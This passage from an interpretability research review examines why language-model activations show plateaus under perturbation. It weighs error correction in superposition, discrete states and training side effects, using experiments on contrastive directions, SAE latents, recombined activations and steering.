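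The discretization reading is limited in a similar way, because no single layer appears to sort activations into classes that the rest of the model then uses. If discrete states exist, they form over many layers, and the layers in between still receive graded values. In the calculation above, an activation that starts at 0.45 is at 0.26 after four layers, still between the two states. How discrete a model's states are would then depend on which layer a researcher examines.

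The side-effect reading fits gradual sharpening without adjustment. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues saw the contrast between sensitive and insensitive areas increase from block to block in an image classifier, and their explanation did not require superposition. But repeated weak error correction would produce the same curves. Interpolation between two prompts follows only one path, so it cannot show whether the MLP blocks flatten the response equally in every direction or respond more strongly along feature directions.

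## Whether the robustness singles out feature directions

Plateaus alone cannot show whether a model is correcting errors or is robust for some other reason, but comparing its robustness along different directions might. Error correction for superposition has to leave features intact, while a model that is robust for other reasons need not treat feature directions differently. There is no list of the model's true features, so every experiment has to use a substitute for them.

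### Directions toward other activations

In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel moved one real activation toward another from an unrelated text. In all their examples, the output changed earlier than when they moved the activation toward a random one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

They then tested whether such a direction is a local peak of sensitivity. They mixed it with two random directions in various proportions and measured how far they had to rotate the activation toward each mixture before the KL divergence reached 0.5. The unmixed direction needed the smallest rotation, but two random directions cover very little of a 768-dimensional space.

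These directions have the flaw described earlier, that each one subtracts the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim replaced them with differences between two other activations, x₁ and x₂. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, then

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] dᵢ

The constant offset cancels, leaving a weighted sum of feature directions. With this change, directions built from real activations had barely more effect than those built from covariance-matched random vectors. The original result therefore no longer supports the idea that models treat features specially.

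Their explanation of what went wrong is incomplete. Both kinds of direction in the original comparison subtracted the original activation, so the subtraction could explain why one had more effect than the other only if it made up a larger share of one than of the other, which they did not measure. The new directions may also be weak substitutes for features. As Lee notes in an earlier online version of the work, they contain features with a negative sign, which may have no meaning in the model. The correction removes a piece of evidence that the model treats feature directions specially, but it is not strong evidence against this.

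### SAE directions in GPT-2

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide more specific candidates for feature directions. Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as isotropic random changes of the same size. The SAEs' errors seemed to lie in the directions that affect the model's predictions most.

Lee and Heimersheim's covariance-matched baseline mostly closed this gap. The reconstructions had a larger effect than the baseline in some layers and a smaller effect in others. The errors are still not random noise, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Reconstruction errors and random changes can therefore have the same average effect on the output without being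 alike.

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations at layer 6 along single SAE latents that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tried, these latents had more effect on average than isotropic directions. Relative to covariance-matched directions, the effect varied by SAE and was larger for those with a low L0, the average number of latents active at once. This may be because sparser SAEs find directions closer to the model's true features, but Lee mentions that their latents may instead lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

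End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions rather than to reproduce the activation itself, so their latents should be closer to what the model computes with than those of ordinary SAEs. Yet at a similar L0 of about 30, end-to-end latents had less effect on the output than ordinary ones, at least for small pushes. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end latents are more isotropic. If so, the test still measures how activations vary as much as it measures which directions are features.

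### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. Preliminary experiments in March 2026 tested three such directions: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each came from 30 matched pairs of prompts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers took ten other prompts of one class, rotated their activations toward the opposite class at an early layer, and measured the response at the second-to-last layer.

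Contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than differences between random web texts did. SAE latents mostly behaved like the random differences, whether they were strongly active on the prompt, typical of the opposite class, or picked at random. The gap between contrastive and other directions remained when the researchers used straight-line perturbations, other measures of the response, or a later starting layer.

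When a commenter asked how often the model answered in Chinese after such a perturbation, the author replied that in Qwen3 the share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80%, at a rotation of about 20°. The output started to change at about the same angle as the late activations, so in this case leaving the plateau coincided with a change in the concept that the direction was supposed to represent. The author added that the effect varied with the prompt and the concept.

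These experiments may partly repeat the problem that Lee and Heimersheim identified. The direction from English to Mandarin is the average Mandarin activation minus the average English one, and the researchers applied it to English prompts. Rotation uses only the part of the direction perpendicular to the whole activation, but that part can still weaken the features that mark the text as English.

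A more basic limitation is that a network can be highly sensitive to a feature direction without correcting errors. The language of a text affects nearly every later word, so even a purely linear network could respond more strongly to a change of language than to a random change. To show that a mechanism singles out features, researchers also need to compare each feature direction with a mixture of features that is equally important to the model's predictions.

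### Measuring mixtures of two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made this comparison in June 2026. If each feature has its own threshold, a push split between two features should have to be longer to cross a threshold than a push along one, because each feature receives only part of it. They tested each pair of candidate directions as follows.

1. Make the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and give each a length of 1. Call the results d₁ and d₂.
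2. Form the mixture d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. At φ = 0° this is the first direction, at 90° it is the second, and at 45° it is an even mixture.
3. Rotate 30 activations toward the mixture. The activations come from layer 2, at the last token of five-token web texts. Take the median response at the second-to-last layer.
4. Find the plateau-breaking angle α(φ), at which this median passes a threshold. The threshold is half the maximum response along d₁ or d₂, whichever maximum is smaller, so both pure directions are certain to reach it.
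5. Repeat for other values of φ.

To summarize the results, they assume that the response to a perturbation v has the form

R(v) = F( Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p )

Here fᵢ are the directions the model responds to, wᵢ are their weights, and F is some function of the total. The exponent p determines how much it matters whether a perturbation is concentrated on one direction or spread over several.

For the mixture, the projections onto d₁ and d₂ are ‖a‖ sin α cos φ and ‖a‖ sin α sin φ, where ‖a‖ is the length of the activation. The other directions should contribute little if they are nearly perpendicular to both. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a fixed level, and the plateau-breaking angles along the pure directions, α₁ and α₂, determine the two weights. Substituting them gives

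(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and the model responds as readily to a mixture as to either direction alone. As p grows, the curve approaches a square. In the limit, each direction has an independent threshold, and the plateau ends only when one of the two projections reaches its threshold.

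Dividing each axis by its own plateau-breaking angle makes p independent of how sensitive the model is to either direction by itself. This removes the objection that the model may just be more sensitive to language than to random changes.

In Gemma-2-9B, a pair of contrastive directions for wealth and gender had an exponent of 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the fitted curve. To check that the mixture had a sensible meaning, the researchers steered the model toward poverty and femininity together, and it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a homeless woman.

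### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

At p = 2, the sum in the response model is a quadratic form:

Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ · v)² = vᵀAv, with A = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ fᵢᵀ

The matrix A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the space has dimensions, however many features contribute to it. These eigenvalues and their perpendicular eigenvectors determine the sensitivity in every direction, so if there are more features than dimensions, the model cannot have a separate peak of sensitivity for each feature.

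Three features in a plane, with 60° between neighbouring directions and equal weights, show the problem. For a push of length 1 at any angle θ,

cos² θ + cos²(θ − 60°) + cos²(θ − 120°) = 3/2

The model is equally sensitive in every direction unless the weights are unequal. In that case, one direction is most sensitive and sensitivity falls smoothly on either side of it, so at most one of the three features can lie in that direction.

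The exponent has to exceed 2 even without superposition. If features are perpendicular but have unequal weights, a mixture of two highly sensitive features still has more effect than the least sensitive feature alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make the same point. An exponent above 2 is therefore not specific evidence for superposition.

An exponent above 2 also does not always give features a larger total than mixtures. For the three features in the plane, p = 3 gives a total of 1.25 along a feature and about 1.30 halfway between two features, and the total is larger along a feature only above p = 4. In a larger space, features overlap less and a smaller exponent is enough. With 20,000 equally weighted features in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier illustration of error correction, p = 2.3 gives a total of about 2.6 along a single feature and about 3.7 along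 the direction with the largest total squared overlap with all the features. The total along a single feature exceeds the total along this mixture only above an exponent of about 2.6.

Real features may be arranged more favourably than random ones. Still, if 2.3 were the true exponent and the same formula applied to all features at once, the model might fail to protect single features from some large mixtures.

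### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature in Gemma-2-9B. The first was 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment and honesty, 10 for natural languages, and 9 for programming languages. They used only the 318 pairs of these directions with a cosine below 0.1, because making strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent. The second was the 33 SAE latents most active on a sample of web text. The third came from MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner that searches for the directions with the largest effect on later activations.

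The three controls were isotropic random directions, random-difference directions and PCA directions. Each random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated texts, so it differs from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept. The activations vary most along the PCA directions.

| Direction | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median | Extra push for an even mixture, at the mean |
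|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 1% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 1% |

The last column follows from the superellipse equation. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, an even mixture needs

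2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the push, where the push is the sine of the rotation angle. At p = 2.3, it has to be about 5% larger. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20°, the even mixture breaks it at 21°. With fully independent thresholds, the mixture would need a 41% larger push, or a rotation of 29°. The measured effect is therefore consistent but small, and the model is much closer to treating all mixtures alike than to having a separate threshold for each feature.

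The contrastive result also appeared in five models from other families: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It remained when the researchers varied the layers, threshold, type of text, token position and measure of response, and when they used straight-line perturbations instead of rotations. The mean exponent for contrastive directions was between 2.24 and 2.63 in all these tests. The result is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one model or metric. The SAE result is less secure, since it comes from one SAE at one layer of Gemma.

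Another test gradually rotated both members of a contrastive pair toward random directions. Over 40 pairs, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2. The exponent therefore depends on how closely the perturbations follow the contrastive directions, but this does not show that those directions are the model's features.

### A toy network with known features

The researchers therefore repeated the test in a small denoising network, designed by Vaintrob, in which they knew the features. Its input is a list of features, two of which are on, with random noise added to all of them. It has to return the clean list. There are 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as the 1,024 hidden neurons, so the network has to do this in superposition. It computes

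y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · E x)

where x is the noisy input and E is a random matrix with entries of −1, 0 and 1, most of them 0. Each feature thus has a random set of neurons, much as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The function tanh³ is nearly flat around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it suppresses small inputs more strongly than large ones. The researchers did not train the matrix. They chose the share of nonzero entries and the two scale factors, c_in and c_out, to minimize the error.

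The true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and the exponent increased with the number of features per neuron. As the researchers rotated the directions away from the features, the exponent fell toward 2. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8, it was 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as for contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that 2.3 is probably a lower bound on the exponent for a language model's features, since contrastive directions are unlikely to match those features exactly.

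This supports the method, because the test finds feature-specific error correction in a network that has it. The lower-bound estimate depends more heavily on the toy network. A language model may lose sensitivity at a different rate as directions move away from its features. The researchers also put little weight on the exact exponents, because the toy network has only two layers and binary features.

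In this network, results for pairs of features also seem to be a poor guide to larger mixtures. In the version with 8,192 features, a push along a single feature broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and a random direction at 5.93. If the formula fitted to pairs, which had an exponent of 2.91, also applied to all 8,192 features with equal weights, a random direction would need a push about 3.5 times as long as a feature direction. The actual ratio was only about 1.4.

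Large mixtures matter most for error correction because interference spreads over thousands of features. Testing mixtures of 3, 10 or 100 candidate features would show how quickly a language model's tolerance increases. At an exponent of 2.3, the formula gives an extra push of 16% for an even mixture of 10 perpendicular features and 35% for one of 100, but the toy network is a reason not to rely on such extrapolations.

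### Exponents above 2 without superposition

For a small perturbation v, a smooth network's response in L2 distance is approximately ‖Jv‖, where J is the Jacobian. The square of this response is a quadratic form in v, so the exponent is 2. An exponent above 2 requires a nonlinear response, but every explanation of plateaus involves a nonlinear response.

A simple threshold can produce the measured exponent without any interference to correct. Suppose a network has two features in two dimensions and reads each through a ReLU that outputs zero for values below 1. The response is the L2 distance at the output, and the plateau counts as broken when it reaches 8. A push along one feature must then have a length of 9. An even mixture of length s moves both readings by s/√2, so the response is

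√2 · (s/√2 − 1) = s − √2

This reaches 8 at s ≈ 9.41, which is 4.6% more than 9, just as at an exponent of 2.3. The network has as many dimensions as features and no interference. Its thresholds could serve some other purpose, such as ignoring weak evidence. Like the account that came out of Chan and Heimersheim's discussion, the example has features that the model reads along fixed directions and units that respond only above a threshold.

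The small number of directions tested is another gap in the argument for superposition. With an exponent of 2, the number of features that have their own peaks cannot exceed the number of dimensions. But the researchers tested only 33 directions of each kind, and the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions. Nobody has shown that a model singles out more directions than it has dimensions.

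The random and random-difference controls show that the fitting procedure does not produce high exponents by itself, but they do not show that only features have high exponents. A mixture of two random directions is itself a random direction, so on average it should break the plateau at about the same angle as the originals. The exponent should then be close to 2 for almost any network, with or without error correction. Nearly the same is true of random-difference directions, because each already averages many unrelated differences. The PCA directions are a better control in this respect, because a mixture of two of them is not another direction of the same kind.

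The MELBO result is also weaker than it looks, because its interval almost reaches 2 and the search that finds these directions maximizes their effect on later layers. If the response is not quadratic, such a search will tend to find directions that affect later layers more than their mixtures do, whether or not the directions are features. The contrastive directions are stronger evidence because the researchers chose them by meaning rather than sensitivity.

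Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim hoped to find features by searching for directions with the highest exponent. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. This also makes their candidates' exponents harder to interpret, because a high exponent may come from a property that features share with other directions.

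### Two results for SAE latents

The experiments from March and June 2026 measured different things, so their results on SAE latents are compatible even though they seem to disagree. In March the latents mostly behaved like random directions. In June their mean exponent was 2.28, compared with about 2 for random directions.

The March experiments compared how far activations had to rotate along each kind of direction. The exponent doesn't reflect this distance, because the fit divides by the angle at which each direction breaks the plateau. Suppose a random direction and two SAE latents all break the plateau at 40°, so the March comparison finds no difference between them. If an even mixture of the two latents breaks the plateau only at 42°, their exponent is about 2.3. That 2° difference would be hard to see in plots of individual responses.

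The researchers had a practical reason to remove overall sensitivity, since the single threshold they first tried did not work for all directions. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70, so the least sensitive directions never reached the threshold and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost immediately.

The choice of latents also differed. The March experiments used latents that were strongly active on the prompt, typical of the opposite class, or random. The June study used the latents that were most active across a large sample of web text, and tested them on other texts. These latents may be unusually close to true features, or unusually important to the model. Applying both measurements to the same latents would show how much of the difference in results comes from this choice.

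If an error-correction mechanism suppresses generic directions, a perturbation along a single feature should take effect at a smaller size than one along a random direction or a mixture of features. Contrastive directions met both predictions, but SAE latents met only the one about mixtures, and only in one model. SAE latents are therefore weaker evidence that the model's error correction works with the features that SAEs find.

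### Other interpretations and replication

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could instead come from learned robustness or from a return to a manifold. They argue that their main result does not depend on which explanation is correct, because in either case the network responds differently to the candidate directions than to their mixtures.

Basins with suitable boundaries could also produce exponents above 2. Suppose a stable region has one roughly flat boundary where the text changes from male to female and another where it changes from wealthy to poor. The region has a corner in the plane of these two directions. A push along either direction reaches a boundary sooner than a push along an even mixture of the two, just as it would if the two features had independent thresholds. The exponent therefore does not distinguish a model that rounds each feature from one that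 has discrete regions whose boundaries line up with concepts.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Borobia and colleagues cite the result as perturbation-based evidence for feature-specific error correction, but they study the geometry of feature dictionaries and the readouts of small trained networks. A single research team found the agreement across six models, using the same method and the same set of contrastive concepts. The effect is only about 5%, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the test with its own prompts and with controls that are harder to tell apart from features.

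## What plateaus imply for superposition and for sums of features

The experiments on feature directions pushed a real activation along one direction or a mixture of two. Most interpretability work relies on the broader assumption that every activation is a sum of features. That assumption combines three claims, and plateaus affect each differently.

### Decomposition, recombination and additivity

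The decomposition claim is that a real activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few feature directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis with the added condition that few features are active at once.

Under the recombination claim, if a researcher picks any set of features, say 20, gives them ordinary strengths and adds them up, the later layers should process the sum as they would an activation from real text.

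The additivity claim is about effects on later layers. If F is the rest of the model, and u and v are pushes along feature directions, then

F(x + u + v) − F(x) ≈ [F(x + u) − F(x)] + [F(x + v) − F(x)]

The effects of separate pushes don't add when the combined push crosses a plateau's boundary. Suppose the output hardly changes until a push along some feature reaches length 8, and then jumps. Two pushes of length 5 along that feature each do almost nothing alone, but together they have length 10 and make the output jump.

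Additivity can still hold elsewhere. Any smooth function is nearly additive for small enough pushes, including deep inside a plateau, though there is little effect to add there. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that plateaus raise questions about continuous feature representations, but they also show a fairly straight curve for one pair of prompts. Two effects can also both be recognisable in the output without adding up exactly. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B toward poverty and femininity at once, the text showed both.

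Plateaus don't affect the claim that activations decompose into sums of features, because that claim doesn't cover how later layers respond to those activations. For example, the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues receives an exact sum of features plus interference, yet its response is flat, then steep, then flat again.

Plateaus can test the claim that features can be recombined, meaning that the model treats any sparse sum of features like a real activation. Real activations in GPT-2 small have clearer plateaus than random ones, so if the claim is right, artificial sums should have clear plateaus too. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel predicted this for real activations with a couple of SAE latents added or removed. Giglemiani and colleagues then went further and replaced all the active latents.

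### Building activations from SAE latents

They worked with the same model and the same 10-token web texts, and altered the activation just before the second layer. To build an artificial activation, they encoded a real one with an SAE, kept the strengths of its active latents, and swapped the latents themselves for others. They chose the replacements in three ways:

- At random.
- Matched for sparsity. Each replacement comes from the 10 latents that are active about as often as the original.
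- Structured. The strongest latent gives way to one of similar sparsity whose cosine with it is close to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations when measured from the SAE's constant offset. Each remaining latent gives way to one that makes the same angle with the new strongest latent as the old one made with the old.

The strongest latent is treated differently from the others because it accounts for about 49% of the total strength on average, compared with about 10% for the next strongest.

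In the first experiment, the researchers used the artificial activations as targets and moved real activations toward them in straight lines, in 100 steps of length 0.5. They recorded the step at which the L2 distance after the last layer rose most steeply. An early rise means the model is sensitive to that target. They did 1,000 runs for each kind of target, then repeated the runs with steps that each covered 1% of the way to the target, so that the distance to the target no longer mattered.

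The table also gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic between each kind of target and real targets. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

| Target | Steepest step, fixed steps | KS | Steepest point, % of the way | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |
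| Sparsity-matched latents | 49.6 | 0.28 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 52.5 | 0.45 | 64.9 | 0.62 |

With fixed steps, structured targets nearly match real ones, but they match less closely as the recipe uses less information. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relations between a real activation's latents matter, and that the activation is not just a "bag of SAE latents".

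This conclusion is weaker with relative steps. The differences between the three recipes become small, and random latents come closer to real targets than either of the other two do. This order comes from the paper's table, which contradicts its text about random latents. A structured recipe without the 0.42 cosine requirement did best on this measure, with a KS of 0.17.

Distance explains most of the change. A step of fixed length removes more of the original activation if the target is close. Two activations of length L with a cosine of c are

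L · √(2(1 − c))

apart, so requiring a cosine of 0.42 puts a structured target at about the right distance. Dividing the two averages in the table gives rough distances of 40 for real targets, 39 for structured ones, 43 for sparsity-matched ones and 46 for random latents. Much of the success of structured targets with fixed steps is therefore a match in distance.

Covariance-matched random targets and sums of SAE latents are both about 40 away, but the output changes much later on the way to the random targets than on the way to any sum of latents. SAE latents therefore capture something about the model beyond the mean and covariance of its activations, although by this measure it hardly matters which latents are combined.

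### Plateaus around artificial activations

In the second experiment, the researchers started from the artificial activations and again counted the steps until the L2 distance passed 20. Real activations took the most steps, structured ones took about as many as covariance-matched random ones, and sparsity-matched ones took the fewest. An activation built from SAE latents can therefore be less robust than a covariance-matched random one, which is evidence against recombination, at least for these latents.

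L2 distance rises even before the jump, so an activation can pass the threshold of 20 early because its plateau is either short or steep. The result therefore shows that artificial activations have weaker plateaus, but not that their plateaus end sooner.

The SAE's imperfect reconstructions could have caused the difference, so Giglemiani and colleagues also tested reconstructions of real activations without changing the latents. As targets, these reconstructions gave almost the same results as the original activations, with a mean steepest step of 41.5 instead of 41.1 and a KS of 0.02. With relative steps, the change came slightly later, at 53.3% of the way instead of 51.6%. The reconstructions also had plateaus around them. The researchers conclude that most of the difference comes from how they chose the latents, not from reconstruction error.

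The check is stronger evidence against reconstruction error than it is evidence that the latents are the model's features. In GPT-2 small, a plateau can extend over a distance of about 38. If the reconstruction error is much smaller than that, the reconstruction lies inside the original activation's plateau and will seem to have a plateau of its own, whether or not the latents are the model's features.

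The study covers one layer of one small model, one set of SAEs, and changes to the last token only. No replication in a larger model seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest later work is the barrier test by Finlayson and colleagues, who did not apply it to sums of SAE latents. The test would be well suited to such sums because it does not depend on a single threshold.

### What could have gone wrong

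The recipes left out many relations between latents. The 21 or so active latents in an activation form about 210 pairs. The structured recipe fixes the angle between the strongest latent and each of the others, so it controls only about 20 of those pairs. It also ignores which latents tend to occur together. For example, early in the network, the strongest latent may mostly represent the current word, and a recipe could then combine a latent for the word "seven" with latents for contexts in which only a verb fits.

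Latents that are active together have an average cosine of 0.29, well above the roughly 0.04 typical of random directions in 768 dimensions. Either GPT-2 does not keep features that occur together nearly perpendicular, or the latents share components that a better dictionary would separate.

The fault could also lie with the SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained SAEs on data that excluded certain combinations of active latents, and reports that the SAEs fail on those combinations. To find the cause, it compares SAEs with methods that solve for each sample's active features separately, including some that use the true dictionary. This failure is in reading features from an activation, whereas Giglemiani and colleagues built activations from chosen latents. Still, an SAE trained only on the usual combinations may learn directions that work only in those combinations.

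Another possibility is that some features need more than one dimension. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes an activation as

x = Σᵢ Sᵢ fᵢ

where each fᵢ can be a list of numbers instead of a single strength, and Sᵢ places it in its own subspace. One example is a feature whose values form a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents, each active on its own arc. On a circle of radius 1, two latents 90° apart, both at strength 1, add up to a vector 1.41 long, and two opposite latents cancel. Neither result is a possible value of the feature. Decomposition would still be true in this case, but recombining SAE latents freely would produce activations that the model never encounters.

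So the experiment does not refute the view that activations are sums of features. Every activation could be a sum of features even if most sums of features never occur as activations. To find what goes wrong, a researcher could replace one latent, then two, then five, and see when the plateau weakens. The latents replaced should include the strongest ones, because replacing a weak one probably leaves the activation inside the original plateau. Replacing so few latents would also be closer to Heimersheim and Mendel's prediction, which concerned only a couple.

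### What error correction would imply

If plateaus come from error correction, later layers discard small feature values, so a list of everything in an activation includes much that the model never uses. The relevant description would list only the features above their thresholds, plus their strengths if the correction preserves them.

How an error is spread over features would then matter more than its size. In the earlier illustration with 4,096 dimensions, a random error had to be about 13 times as long as an error along a single inactive feature to switch any feature on, which makes its squared length about 170 times as large.

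Giglemiani and colleagues cite a result by Lindsey that fits this account. Removing an SAE latent harmed the model's performance much more than doubling its strength, and weakening it did almost as much damage as removing it. On/off features would produce this pattern, because a doubled feature is still on and a sufficiently weakened one is off. But doubling a correct feature may also be harmless in a graded model, because the feature still favors the right answer.

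The weak plateaus around artificial activations are hard to explain with the simplest version of error correction. The layer designed by Hänni and colleagues works for any sufficiently sparse combination of features, including combinations that never occurred in training. If SAE latents were the features and GPT-2 had such layers, sparsity-matched activations should have had strong plateaus. A proponent of error correction can reply that the latents are not the features, or that the layers correct only the interference that common combinations cause. The second reply makes the theory harder to distinguish from learned robustness.

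Of the three readings, only error correction makes plateaus direct evidence for computation in superposition, and only if there is also evidence that the correction favours feature directions. One example of such evidence is the small preference for single directions over mixtures found in six models, one of which also showed it with SAE latents.

### What discrete states would imply

If plateaus mark discrete states, the region that contains an activation may describe it better than the directions that add up to it. Janiak and colleagues suggest that regions align with differences in meaning, though their evidence is limited. Giglemiani and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of their curves, in which the steep change usually fell between 30% and 70% of the way to a real target. They suggest that the model treats a mixture of the original and target activations as the original plus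 noise before that stretch, and as the target plus noise after it.

The meaning of a direction would then depend on the starting point. Adding the same vector could move one activation across a boundary but leave another within its region, so a label such as "the direction for French" would be reliable only near the activations used to test it.

This reading weakens the link between plateaus and superposition. Ten independent on/off features create 1,024 regions but need only ten perpendicular directions to represent them. A model can therefore have far more regions than dimensions without having more features than dimensions.

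Regions don't make features unnecessary. Researchers could list a few dozen regions, but if ten yes-or-no distinctions produced 1,024 regions, they would want to name the distinctions instead, and those are features. Regions would be a better unit only if they did not break down into independent distinctions. The weak plateaus around artificial activations fit that possibility, because activations made by recombining latents might then fall between regions.

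### What a side effect would imply

If plateaus are a side effect of training, they are about as likely with superposition as without it, so finding one is weak evidence of how many features a model has or how it computes with them.

If training makes the model robust around activations that texts produce, that would explain why plateaus are weaker around artificial activations, since a sum of arbitrarily chosen latents is not an activation that texts produce. But this explanation does not predict how strong the remaining plateau should be, or why sparsity-matched sums did worse than covariance-matched random vectors.

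Plateaus could still help researchers judge whether an edited activation resembles those the model normally produces. If it lacks the plateau typical of real activations, the model's behaviour after the edit may be suspect. This check would be rough, because Finlayson and colleagues found low sensitivity around random activations too.

### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If activations have plateaus, weak steering should do almost nothing, and the effect should then appear over a narrow range of strengths as steering increases. If effects were additive, steering at half the strength would have half the effect.

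Several studies report this pattern. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), small boosts to an SAE latent hardly changed the responses, while large ones produced nonsense or repetition. Most responses were either on topic or completely derailed, and the boost at which the average score fell to 30 out of 100 varied between latents. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models toward choosing a particular tool. In eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy became high between steering strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 and did not decline at the higher strengths tested. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the practical problem that too little steering fails to change behaviour and too much degrades it.

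These patterns can occur without plateaus. A model choosing between two tools switches when one score overtakes the other, so its accuracy can jump even if the scores change linearly. Derailed text also leads to more derailed text, because each nonsensical word becomes part of the input for the next. To connect the steering threshold with the plateau boundary, researchers would have to measure both on the same prompts, as the March 2026 experiment on English and Mandarin began to do.

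In the most direct test, Finlayson and colleagues steered English activations into the Chinese basin. Aiming for the basin raised the share of Chinese tokens only from 68.1% to 69.1% on Wikipedia, where they had tuned the fixed steering strength, but by about three percentage points on other web text. An "oracle" that kept the best strength for each activation reached 79.1% on Wikipedia and 82.4% on the other text. The basins therefore account for about 9% of the possible improvement on Wikipedia and 41% on the other text.

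If regions matter more than directions, steering should aim to move an activation into a particular region. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, do something similar without locating any regions. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from Llama models. After steering an activation, they mix it half and half with random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation closer to those that texts produce.

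The test covered 500 random SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. At the same strength of the intended concept, the cleaned-up activations gave more fluent text than ordinary steering. In one example, ordinary steering toward scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about determining a method, while the cleaned-up version produced a grammatical sentence about testing methods.

The need for this outside help suggests that the model's own layers don't return every activation to the surface of real ones. But the steering vectors in these experiments were often at least as long as the activation itself, which is further than the plateau in GPT-2 small extends, so the model may well correct small deviations and fail on large ones. The result therefore fits a return to a smooth surface, but it also fits any other account in which the model is most robust near real activations.

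### Judging SAE reconstructions

Researchers often judge an SAE by replacing activations with its reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Plateaus make it easier for an SAE to score well on this test. Rotating an activation by 40° produces a change whose squared length is 47% of the activation's, and in GPT-2 small a random rotation of that size hardly changed the output. An SAE could therefore miss a large part of an activation and still score well if its errors point in directions that hardly affect the output.

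A good score thus shows that the model tolerates the reconstruction error, not that the latents are the model's units of computation. If the model corrects errors, a bad score is more informative, because it suggests that the reconstruction errors concentrate on directions that matter. Gurnee's finding about reconstruction errors seemed to show such a concentration, but a better baseline removed most of the effect.

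Luo and colleagues compared SAE reconstructions with real activations as a group, using the Fréchet distance:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two groups, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real activations was 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 5.93 for activations that the diffusion model generated from pure noise, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. SAE reconstructions therefore differ somewhat from real activations even in their means and covariances.

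The Fréchet distance uses only means and covariances, so covariance-matched random vectors would have a distance near zero from real activations, even though they lack clear plateaus in GPT-2 small. A low distance therefore does not show that the model processes a set of activations like real ones, though a high distance can show that the set is unrealistic.

SAE-like replacements can also remove the mechanism that would correct their errors. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks with sparse latents. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could pass from one layer to the next.

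This does not necessarily contradict the idea that models absorb small errors, because plateaus in GPT-2 Large depend on the MLP blocks, which the transcoders replace. Replacing only one block raised the loss by just 0.13 to 0.19, so the remaining blocks may have absorbed the errors. But a single replacement also makes fewer errors in total, and transcoders trained on errors did badly on clean inputs too. The comparison therefore suggests that MLP blocks correct errors but does not establish it.

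### Graded and multi-dimensional features

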